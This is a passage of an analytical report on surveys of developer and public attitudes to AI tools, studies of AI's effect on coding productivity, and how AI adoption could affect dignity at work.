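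Favourable views did become stronger. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents with a very favourable view rose from 23% to 32%, while the share with a very unfavourable view fell from 10% to 7%. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (2026), Segal and Rachitsky report that among tech workers more broadly, about half feel amplified by AI and the other half shaken by it. Stack Overflow's respondents were less evenly divided, but they were asked about tools, not about their sense of their own value.

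### What does "87% trust AI" mean?

Stack Overflow says that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase" from 31% the year before. The two figures come from different questions. In 2025 the question was how much developers trusted the accuracy of the output, with answers running from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 it asked them to choose the circumstances in which they trusted it:

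| Answer in 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows (48.0 + 16.3 + 16.3 + 6.6 = 87.2). More than half of these respondents said they trust AI when they can easily check its work. A programmer who tests all AI code and discards whatever fails could choose that answer. The same programmer might have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 because they knew the code was often wrong, in which case they would have moved from the distrustful group to the trusting one without changing their mind.

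The 2026 answer options also did not include a neutral one. In 2024, 27% of respondents neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and in 2025 about 22% chose none of the four answers that expressed trust or distrust. The published 2024 results include a neutral option, although Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says it was new in 2025.

The 48% are hard to count as trusting or distrusting AI, since people check things they are not willing to rely on. Counting only the two groups who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%. Adding those who trust it for low-risk tasks gives 39%, which is close to the 2025 figure for users, though the questions are too different for the comparison to mean much. The 2026 question is arguably better because the answers show when developers rely on AI. Stack Overflow would need to ask it again in 2027 to show a trend.

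### Hours of use

In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 31% of those who answered said they used AI tools for four or more hours a day, 24% for two to four hours and 26% for one to two. Stack Overflow describes the total as 80% of respondents on its results page, but says in its blog post that a third of daily users reach four hours. If only daily users answered, the share of all developers who use AI for at least an hour a day would be lower, at about 59% if, for example, 73% of developers used AI daily.

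Earlier surveys measured how often developers used AI, not how long they used it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 annual survey, 47% of respondents used AI daily, compared with 58% in its February 2026 survey of almost 900 users. The February survey was far smaller than the annual one, and Stack Overflow designed it with OpenAI, which sells coding tools. Still, the 11-point rise in under a year is consistent with the spread of agents over the same months.

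### Agents under supervision

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, published in May 2026, reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Agent use at work had nearly doubled in a year:

| Use of AI agents at work | 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less often | 8% | 9% |
| Total | 31% | 59% |

Almost all of the growth was in daily use. The April figure could be somewhat high, because people who already use agents may be more likely to answer a survey about them. But the larger yearly survey a few months later found similarly wide use, with 66% of AI users using coding agents.

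Most developers keep their agents under close control. About 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block them from making system changes without approval. Developers are also selective about where they use AI. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% to find and fix bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy or run live systems. Developers can easily spot an error in familiar code before anyone else sees it, while an error in a live payment system may cost customers money before a developer notices. They showed the same preference for easy checking in the trust question, where it was the most popular answer.

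Concern about agents has eased as more people use them. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were worried about accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, and the share for security and privacy fell from 56% to 44%. Stack Overflow wrote in June 2026 that concerns about AI code had grown, but its own figures for agents show a decline.

### Job satisfaction and the threat to jobs

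In 2026, 33% of developers said they were not happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 22% were happy. In 2025, the figures were 28%, 47% and 24% (Stack Overflow, 2025). Stack Overflow links the decline to innovation and uncertainty, but about a third of its respondents were also unhappy in 2024, and 20% were happy. It attributed the better results in 2025 to higher pay. ShiftMag's *80% of developers are unhappy* counted the complacent as unhappy in 2024, and by that method 78% were unhappy in 2026. Agents came into wide use between 2024 and 2026 and these shares hardly changed, so AI doesn't seem to have made developers much happier or unhappier overall.

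In 2024, 12% of respondents said AI was a threat to their current job, 20% weren't sure and 68% said it was not. In 2025, 15% saw a threat, 21% weren't sure and 64% did not. Gallup also found a figure of 15% among American employees in 2025, though its question covered the next five years. Developers therefore didn't seem especially fearful that year, despite working with tools that write code. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, those who used AI put the risk to their jobs at about 26%, but someone who gives that estimate could still reasonably say that AI is not a threat.

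The rise in perceived threat is also hard to measure, because the 2024 question went only to AI users and the 2025 question went to all respondents. The actual increase may be larger than the reported one. In Hartley and colleagues' survey of workers, AI users saw a higher risk than non-users, and if the same is true of developers, adding non-users in 2025 lowered the figure. Stack Overflow also reports in its retrospective that people learning to code became less uncertain about the threat, but it compares learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025.

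### Do other surveys agree?

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025 for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025). It also relied on volunteers, but did more to correct for this. According to its *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025), it recruited some respondents through paid adverts on other sites and used them as a baseline to weight the rest, so that its own customers wouldn't dominate. About 85% regularly used AI for coding, compared with 79% who used it at all in Stack Overflow's survey that year. Because JetBrains weighted its sample more carefully, its higher figure is slight evidence that Stack Overflow's respondents are less keen on AI than other developers.

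JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that developers cared most about code quality, reliability and security, and also worried about losing control and their sense of professional competence. Stack Overflow similarly found that accuracy and security are the main concerns about agents.

DORA, Google's research programme on how teams build software, provides the best check on changes in trust because it asked about trust in both 2024 and 2025. The share of its respondents with little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from 39% to 30%, while Stack Overflow's distrust figure rose from about 30% to 46%. DORA's samples are also opt-in and its question is different, but the contrast is further evidence that developers who used AI did not lose trust in it in 2025.

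Survey questions about time spent using AI are more comparable. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks people to estimate how many hours they interacted with AI on their most recent day at work. This is easier to answer accurately than a question about a typical day. The median was two hours in 2025. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 55% reported at least two hours, so the median was a little above two.

Smaller surveys of particular groups mostly fit this picture:

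- The Solidity team, which maintains a programming language for blockchain contracts, found that 88% of its developers used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.
- Kulesza (2026), in *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey*, reports that most of 5,379 developers who use Google's Go language now work with AI tools, but that their satisfaction is middling, partly because of quality.
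- *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) summarises the State of AI 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated 56% of their code, up from 28% in 2025.

The last result is based on developers' own estimates, and few people keep count. But it doubled, much as agent use nearly doubled in Stack Overflow's survey.

### Do developers know whether AI makes them faster?

Developers say AI saves them time. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of people who used agents agreed that agents had made them more productive, and 70% agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on particular tasks. JetBrains found that nearly nine in ten AI users thought they saved at least an hour a week, and about one in five thought they saved eight hours or more. But 66% of respondents to the Stack Overflow survey had met AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that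 debugging AI-generated code took longer. Developers could easily overestimate the time AI saves them if they notice how much faster they write code but overlook the time they spend fixing it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

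The 19% slowdown is out of date. The developers were using tools from early 2025, before agents became common, on large projects where they knew the code better than any tool could. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

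Both ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so leaving them out made AI look less useful. Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If someone sets three agents to work and answers email while waiting, it isn't clear how many minutes each task took.

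The first trial's finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better than its finding that AI slowed them down. Even after doing the tasks, the developers believed AI had saved them time, so a survey in which most people report saving time can't establish that they do. But developers may no longer be wrong about the direction of the effect. By 2026, both the surveys and METR's experiment pointed towards a saving, though its size is still uncertain.

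Company records avoid both problems because they count finished work and don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to work without AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

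That is good evidence that AI can raise output a great deal without an obvious loss of quality, but an order to double output gives people a reason to inflate the count. For example, developers can split one change into two smaller ones. A stable share of reversals rules out a large increase in serious mistakes, but the new code could still be hard to maintain.

AI seems to increase coding activity more than it increases finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3). Some of the extra work may be improvements that users haven't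 noticed yet, or experiments that were too expensive to try before. But people still have to review the code, decide what is worth building and persuade others to use it, and AI has sped up those steps less than writing code. A developer may therefore be right that AI has doubled their coding speed, even if their company ships only slightly more software.

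## Do people who use AI more like it more?

Americans who use AI often have a better opinion of it than those who don't, but overall public opinion has not improved as use has spread. The most likely reasons are that people who are already enthusiastic about AI start using it first, and that many users like the tools but expect AI to harm society.

### Use rose and opinion did not

In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in August 2024. About half of these users, or 24% of all adults, used one every day. Yet only 16% of the 5,119 people surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, 31% expected equal amounts of both and 13% weren't sure. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves (23% positive, 31% negative).

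Pew had not asked exactly this question about society before, but in 2024 it asked about AI's effect on the United States, and 17% were positive. Concern about AI in Pew's other surveys also hardly changed over the same period.

Before 2026, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked everybody whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could have answered yes in 2024 and no in 2026, so use may have grown by more than the 16 points measured.

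Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, break down the February results. All figures are percentages.

| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 31 | 48 | 14 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 34 | 39 | 17 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 19 | 38 | 18 |
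| 65 and over | 12 | 23 | 7 | 35 | 15 |

Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect harm. The age gap in expecting harm is partly because 21% of the oldest group weren't sure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among people who gave a view, 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected harm. Heavy use doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because people aged 30 to 49 were as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots daily but were barely more pessimistic than people aged 50 to 64.

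Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, whereas men were 11 percentage points ahead in 2024. But women were about twice as likely to expect AI to have a bad effect on them as a good one (33% and 17%), while men were evenly split. Men are also still more likely to use chatbots daily (27%, compared with 20% of women).

### Trust and frequency of use

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) compares people's opinions of AI with how often they use it in their personal lives. NORC surveyed 1,090 adults from its AmeriSpeak panel, a probability sample, in November 2025.

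| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Trust AI's information at least somewhat | Expect AI to make society better | Expect AI to make society worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 19% | 65% |

Software developers who use AI daily also trust it more than those who use it weekly. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. But people who trust AI are more likely to use it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

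### What should happen as use spreads

An invented example shows why the flat national totals are puzzling. Suppose 70% of chatbot users and 30% of non-users approve of AI. When use grows from 33% to 49%, overall approval should rise from 43% to 50%:

0.33 × 70 + 0.67 × 30 ≈ 43

0.49 × 70 + 0.51 × 30 ≈ 50

Users approve of AI more than non-users do, so if chatbot use rises and overall approval stays at 43%, approval must have fallen among users, non-users or both. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 160 people in a group of 1,000 start using chatbots, and half of those 160 approved of AI all along. Their approval rate of 50% is above the non-users' 30% but below the users' 70%. When they switch, approval falls to 63% among users and 24% among non-users, and the total stays at 43%.

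In both August and November 2025, NORC found that 37% of adults expected AI to make society better. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI fell from 42% to 38%. If views within each usage group had stayed as they were in August, this increase in use would have raised the 37% by only about one point, which is too small a change for two surveys of 1,100 people to detect. Use grew much faster between April and August, but NORC's April survey did not include the question about society.

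### Keen people start first

Most people who don't use chatbots seem to have decided against them. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason and 45% said they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate, while only 29% cited not knowing how to use them. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that about 60% of non-users stayed away by choice and 40% lacked the knowledge or skills.

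If people's opinions lead them to use AI, and using it does little to change those opinions, then use can spread without improving opinion overall. An experiment can test whether use changes opinions. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a trial at one company, where 86% of developers with experience of GitHub Copilot found AI coding tools useful before the trial, compared with 44% of the others. The researchers then randomly assigned developers who were new to Copilot to use it for three weeks or go without. Among the 35 who used it, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools did not change significantly.

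So some of users' goodwill toward AI probably comes from using it. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded participants who didn't follow their assignment, and developers who disliked Copilot were perhaps the most likely to avoid it. In a later experiment, *Tailored to you* (2026), people also rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used.

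These experiments measured opinions of a tool over a few weeks or sessions. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed the same 114 adults three times over 14 months about AI in general. Between June 2024 and August 2025, the average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the average for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Participants also reported depending on AI more. They appear to have become less excited and less worried as AI became ordinary, whereas young Americans have grown more hostile to it.

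These adults had all taken part in an earlier experiment in which some people had to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mostly to talk about feelings and personal problems, while others carried on as normal. A year later, the chatbot group reported slightly more positive and slightly more negative attitudes toward AI than the others, but chance could easily account for both differences. The study was small enough to have missed a modest effect, but it makes it unlikely that a few weeks of use causes a large, lasting change in general attitudes.

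Users' opinions also appear to have worsened. In early 2026, Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 for *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*. It found that 44% of daily users were excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never used it. But excitement among daily users had fallen by 18 points in a year, and hope by 11. About half of this generation used AI at least weekly in both years, so an influx of less keen users can't explain much of the fall. Gallup questioned a new sample each time, but many young users must have changed their minds.

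### Liking the tool and disliking its effects

People can find a chatbot useful and still think the world would be better off with less AI. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% of adults used chatbots, that means about six in ten users thought they were more productive. The split was clearest among occasional AI users in NORC's survey, where 56% trusted the information AI gave them but 63% expected AI to make society worse.

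People also seem to value chatbots more than they used to. *What is Generative AI Worth?* used choice experiments to estimate how much money Americans would want to give up chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while opinion of AI did not improve. The median was much lower, rising from $3.40 to $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots highly account for most of the average.

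The best experimental evidence comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), in which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Parents had a reason to answer honestly, because their answer determined whether they might receive the subscription or money instead. They would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI than if 20% did.

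Many of the same parents would prefer a world in which no student could use AI. In the first experiment, 44% said so, as did 57% of those who had also read about a study in which students with AI later did worse on tests without it. Parents who had read about the study would still pay just as much for the subscription as the others. If one family gives up AI, other students will still use it, and that family's child might fall behind. The participants were volunteers from an online research site, but the researchers chose at random who read about the study. Workers may face the same choice when their colleagues use AI, though a job differs from a teenager's schooling in many ways.

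This explanation fits older adults better than young ones, who have also become less positive about the tools themselves. In Gallup's survey, the share of young people who agreed AI could help them work faster fell by 10 points to 56%, and eight in ten thought using it would probably make learning harder in the future. Among adults under 30 in Pew's survey, 25% said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said they hurt it.

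### Seeing what AI can replace

Workers who use AI for more hours a week think they are more likely to lose their jobs to it, perhaps because they see how much of their work it can do. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that the share of young workers who think AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. Zach Hrynowski of Gallup told Axios that rising anger about AI may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, and noted that the oldest members of this generation are the angriest.

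Daily users are the least upset about AI, which suggests that using it isn't what upsets people. In Gallup's survey, 28% of daily users were anxious about AI and 18% were angry, compared with 60% and 59% of people who never used it. Anger rose by nine points overall but did not change significantly among daily users. Daily users did become less enthusiastic, but most of the new anger came from people who use AI less. News of layoffs or a failed job search could explain that anger better than experience with AI.

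The Copilot trial doesn't support this explanation either. Before it began, 65% of developers thought AI could not replace them and 10% thought it could. After three weeks of use, they liked the tools more, but there was no significant change in how they felt at work. But Copilot mostly suggested code as people typed, and watching an agent finish a day's work in an hour might have a different effect. A fairer test would be to give agents to randomly chosen workers and ask them about their jobs before and after.

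### Use that people did not choose

Some people use AI because an employer requires it or because a company has built it into something they already used. Change Research polled 1,741 voters in February 2026 for *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, and some complained, in their own words, that AI was being forced on them, particularly in search engines. One had switched search engine and email provider to get away from it. The complaints came from all age groups and both parties, but Change Research doesn't say how many people made them.

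Imposed use would help explain why opinion hasn't improved, because people who are made to use a tool are unlikely to like it. People can also feel pressure to use AI because others do, even when nobody requires it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that parents would pay more for AI when more teenagers used it, but did not think it was any better, so they probably feared their child would fall behind.

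There is little evidence that being required to use AI in itself makes people dislike it. Pew and NORC did not ask users whether they had a choice about using it. Two experiments did assign people to use AI. In one, developers came to like the tools more. In the other, people who talked to a chatbot for five weeks were no more hostile to AI a year later than the other participants. But everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, so the results may not apply to employees who have much less choice, such as those whose managers count their prompts.

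Reading AI summaries in search results is the most common way people use AI without asking for it. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, more than the share who use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user reads them, 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot. That is more than a fifth of the people Pew counts as non-users, and their opinion of AI may depend partly on the summaries.

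## How could AI tools affect dignity at work?

AI tools could harm people's dignity at work, even if nobody loses a job, by taking over the decisions and skills that earn them respect. They could also improve it by taking over work that people find dull or degrading. Both effects are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from interviews, imagined scenarios and survey questions about topics related to dignity.

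### What dignity means

Dignity has two main senses. One is the worth that every person has equally because they are a person, and that nobody can earn or lose. The 18th-century philosopher Immanuel Kant contrasted this worth with a price, because anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent and a person cannot. The other sense is the respect that people earn through skill, conduct or position, or that others show them, and this can grow or shrink. A surgeon whose hands begin to shake may lose some of the respect that came with operating, but is worth no less as a person.

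Software cannot reduce anyone's dignity in Kant's sense, but an employer can fail to respect it, for example by dismissing people with an automated message. Workplace dignity combines the two senses. In *Dignity at Work* (2001), the American sociologist Randy Hodson compared dozens of book-length accounts by researchers who had spent long periods observing particular workplaces. He described dignity as the ability to establish a sense of self-worth and to enjoy the respect of others, and identified four main threats to it: abusive or incompetent management, overwork, limits on autonomy, and schemes that ask for workers' involvement but give them little real say.

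Kristen Lucas, who studies workplace communication, adds a third kind of dignity, which she calls "remediated," to inherent worth and earned respect. It comes from courtesy that softens workplace inequalities, as when a manager stops to thank a cleaner by name. An app that assigns the cleaner's shifts may remove the occasion for that exchange.

### Measuring it

Lucas and Thomas (2018), in *Development and validation of the workplace dignity scale*, turned these ideas into a questionnaire of 18 statements. They developed it from focus groups with 62 people, a panel of 11 experts and two surveys of 401 and 542 people. Some statements are about respectful treatment, equality and feeling valued as a person, and others are about whether colleagues recognise the worker's competence. A separate group measures indignity, such as feeling less valued than a piece of equipment.

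*Validating the workplace dignity scale* describes a later test on 812 American workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People answered the statements within each part of the scale very consistently. The scale's statistical model fitted the data reasonably well but missed some of the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The scale therefore seems sound enough for comparing groups of workers, though the boundaries between its parts are less certain.

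The large surveys of AI at work described earlier measure dignity only indirectly. Gallup asks employees whether their job is likely to disappear, and Pew asks whether they are worried or hopeful. The Gallup questions that Makridis analysed, on whether workers feel respected and cared for, come closer to measuring dignity itself. Any indirect measure can mislead. For example, a civil servant with a safe job may have a manager who humiliates them, and a freelancer with complete autonomy may have clients who never reply.

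The dignity scale could also miss some effects of AI, because many of its statements are about how other people treat the worker. Someone whose skills are fading but whose colleagues remain polite might score almost as high as before.

A company could still learn a lot by giving AI tools to a random half of its workers and using the scale before and after. Suppose it wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in engagement that Makridis found among workers who feared for their jobs. The number of workers it would need in each group is

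2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. It would need more if whole teams received the tools together, because people in the same team tend to give similar answers.

### The argument that AI can harm dignity without job losses

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Work supports people's dignity by giving them autonomy, recognised skill, a useful contribution and security.
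2. Adopting AI weakens some of these.
3. So adopting AI can harm dignity even when nobody loses a job.

Imagine an insurance claims handler who decides which claims to pay. Her firm adopts software that recommends a decision, and she must now explain her reasons in writing whenever she departs from the recommendation. Her pay and job title stay the same, but she has less say than before, and a new colleague with a month's training can do the job nearly as well.

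The claim that work supports dignity fits Hodson's findings on autonomy, but it isn't true of every job. In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed eight restaurant workers, three of whom found their jobs routine and not meaningful. People also find worth in their families, friendships and voluntary work, and they don't lose it when they retire. The claim is more convincing for people whose jobs already offer skill, respect and a say in decisions. Many knowledge workers have such jobs, so they have more to lose.

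The evidence that AI weakens these supports is strongest for skill and autonomy. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) cites research in which endoscopists, who examine patients' digestive tracts with a camera, were getting worse at working without AI. Radiographers were anxious about losing skills, clinicians described losing control over decisions, and teachers were unsure how their expertise differed from AI's. Few of these findings are about dignity itself. Losing skill harms a worker's standing only if colleagues or patients notice, and their self-respect only if they mind.

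One objection is that AI can remove drudgery and leave people with the interesting part of the job. Ghosh and colleagues cite Smids and others, who make this case for robots, and a study by Waardenburg of an organisation that automated simple customer-service tasks. Employees there found more meaning in the emotional support they then had time to give, but they were less satisfied because they had lost the rest that easy tasks gave them.

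Removing drudgery improves a job only if the employer lets the worker have some of the time it frees. Suppose a support agent spends 200 minutes a day on 40 five-minute calls and another 200 minutes on ten 20-minute complaints. If a chatbot takes all the short calls and the agent's hours stay the same, the agent will handle 20 complaints a day instead of ten.

AI can also increase autonomy. A small-business owner who can draft a contract without waiting for a lawyer has more control over their work. The evidence on autonomy is mixed, partly because researchers often measure satisfaction instead, and people can be satisfied with a system that makes more of the decisions. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and others in which people felt more capable, and so more satisfied, when AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

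Another objection is that employers cause the harm, not the tools. An earlier study by Sadeghian and colleagues found that people saw more meaning in a job when they thought of AI as a teammate, and less when they thought of it as a superior. Makridis similarly found that frequent AI use was less strongly linked to fear of job loss among workers who felt respected. The objection is largely right, but the conclusion still holds because it is about adopting AI, and employers decide how to adopt it. The objection does change the remedy, since the insurance firm could keep the same software and stop requiring the claims handler to justify her decisions.

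### What IT workers, restaurant staff and doctors expected

Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each between January and April 2024. Eight worked in IT, mostly as software or machine-learning engineers, eight worked in restaurants and eight were doctors. The questions covered "decent" work, meaning basic conditions such as hours, pay and security, and "meaningful" work, which included autonomy, recognition and social image. Participants described their current jobs, then imagined an AI of their choosing at their workplace and said how each aspect of the job would change.

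IT workers mostly imagined assistants that would summarise meetings, plan schedules or suggest code. Restaurant staff imagined robots and software that would take orders, serve food and manage stock, and doctors imagined systems that would fetch patients' histories and spot abnormalities in scans. These are the numbers in each group of eight who expected a given change:

| Expectation | IT workers | Restaurant staff | Doctors |
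| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter working hours | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Autonomy the same or greater | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Less job security | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Less credit and recognition | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Less stimulating tasks | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Work still meaningful | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Doctors were the only group in which many people expected to lose autonomy. Half thought AI would make some decisions for them, while the other half thought they would keep their autonomy as the patient's main caregiver. An IT worker argued that people would remain in charge because someone has to be legally accountable, but doctors are accountable too, so that can't explain the difference. Experience with AI may explain more of it. All eight IT workers already used tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot and were accustomed to directing them, while only one doctor used AI tools regularly, and that was for research.

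The IT workers' confidence may also be out of date, because they gave their answers before coding agents became common. One already felt that AI was forcing him in a single direction and that the industry would have no place for anyone uninterested in it, so he might have little say over his career even if he controlled all of his code.

The doctors' answers about recognition show most clearly how AI could harm earned respect while improving the work. One said that doctors gain respect by remembering details about a patient that others have missed. If AI reminded every doctor of the same details, patients would benefit, but a good memory would no longer set a doctor apart. Five doctors also worried about their income. Three thought hospitals would cut salaries to pay for AI, and two thought patients would turn to AI for a diagnosis.

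All eight restaurant staff thought people would respect them more for being able to work with AI, although four also expected less recognition at work because they would be competing with it. AI may raise the status of people in jobs that others look down on, even if it threatens the status of doctors.

Ghosh and colleagues' abstract lists social image among the things IT workers and doctors expect to get worse, but five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change in how the public saw them. The researchers recorded a decline whenever a group was split between "no change" and "worse". They don't seem to have applied that rule to job security, which they describe as largely unchanged even though three people in each group expected it to fall.

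With eight people in a group, even large differences can arise by chance. If IT workers and doctors in general held the same views on autonomy, about 28% of samples this size would still show a gap at least as wide as seven against four. Six of the doctors worked in Asia, while most of the other participants worked in Europe, so some of the differences between occupations may come from differences between countries or health systems. The study is most useful for the reasons people gave, and a survey could test how common those are.

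### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

Losing a job to AI may affect a person's self-worth differently than losing it to another person. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) tested this in 11 scenario studies and surveys with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America.

In the first experiments, participants imagined a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of those who imagined this as observers preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined that their own job was at stake. Further studies that measured sadness, anger and frustration found the same reversal.

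Granulo and colleagues' explanation is that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing a job to a robot threatens their self-worth less than losing it to a person. But participants saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future because, according to Rotterdam School of Management, they realised that the gap in ability might be permanent and make their skills obsolete. Self-respect and economic security both support dignity at work, and in this case replacement by a robot threatens the first less and the second more.

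Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports the same pattern among people who had recently become unemployed, so it doesn't arise only among those with secure jobs. Participants also felt less threat to their self-worth when they imagined that the new employee relied on technology such as AI. A designer might therefore take it less personally if the person who got their job was faster because of an AI tool than if that person was more skilled.

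The researchers conclude that people who lose jobs to machines need new skills more than help with their self-esteem. That may be less true of people who lose work to generative AI. In 2019 most people probably pictured a factory robot or a piece of office software, and few people measure their worth against either. A copywriter who loses a client to a chatbot can compare the chatbot's work with their own line by line. The restaurant workers who expected less recognition because they would be competing with AI also seem to have compared themselves with machines. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments with a chatbot instead of the robot.

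### The Catholic Church and trade unions

Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic and social questions, starts from the inherent worth of every person. In his 1981 encyclical on human work, *Laborem Exercens*, Pope John Paul II distinguished the objective side of work (its tools and products) from the subjective side (the person who does it). He held that the dignity of work comes mainly from the person. On this view, a machine that produced everything a worker produces would still not replace what is most valuable about the work.

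Pope Leo XIV has applied this teaching to AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented in May 2026, defends the value of jobs that provide a decent living, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo’s denunciation of AI’s danger*. In October he told Vatican employees that AI cannot replace human work (EWTN News, *Pope Leo XIV to Vatican employees*, 2026). He evidently did not mean this as a forecast about employment, since a month later in Argentina he warned that unchecked automation could put countless jobs at risk, and wrote that an algorithm cannot replace "a worker's value" (Open Magazine, *Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at Risk*).

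Leo also said in Argentina that people's access to work should be one measure of how well an economic model serves them. Generous payments to people without jobs would therefore not satisfy him, even if they removed financial insecurity. Someone who thinks people can live equally dignified lives without paid work would disagree, and might see income support as a good substitute for a job lost to AI. Surveys cannot settle this disagreement because it is about the purpose of work.

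Trade unions have welcomed the Pope's position. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said the encyclical read like "a document written by the trade union movement" (O’Connell (2026), in *AFL-CIO president*). Christoph Fuchs, who helped run the replacement experiments, had suggested in 2019 that workers' representatives might resist automation less than outsourcing. Shuler's praise suggests that American union leaders are not indifferent to AI, though it doesn't show how their members feel.

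Church and labour leaders favour similar safeguards, including collective bargaining and human oversight, according to Spirit FM's *As AI reshapes the workplace*. Bargaining makes most sense if the harm depends on how employers use AI, since a union agreement can't make software less capable. It could, however, require a manager to make the final decision on a dismissal, or give the claims handler the right to overrule the software without explaining herself.

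## What happens to professional identity when AI does the core task?

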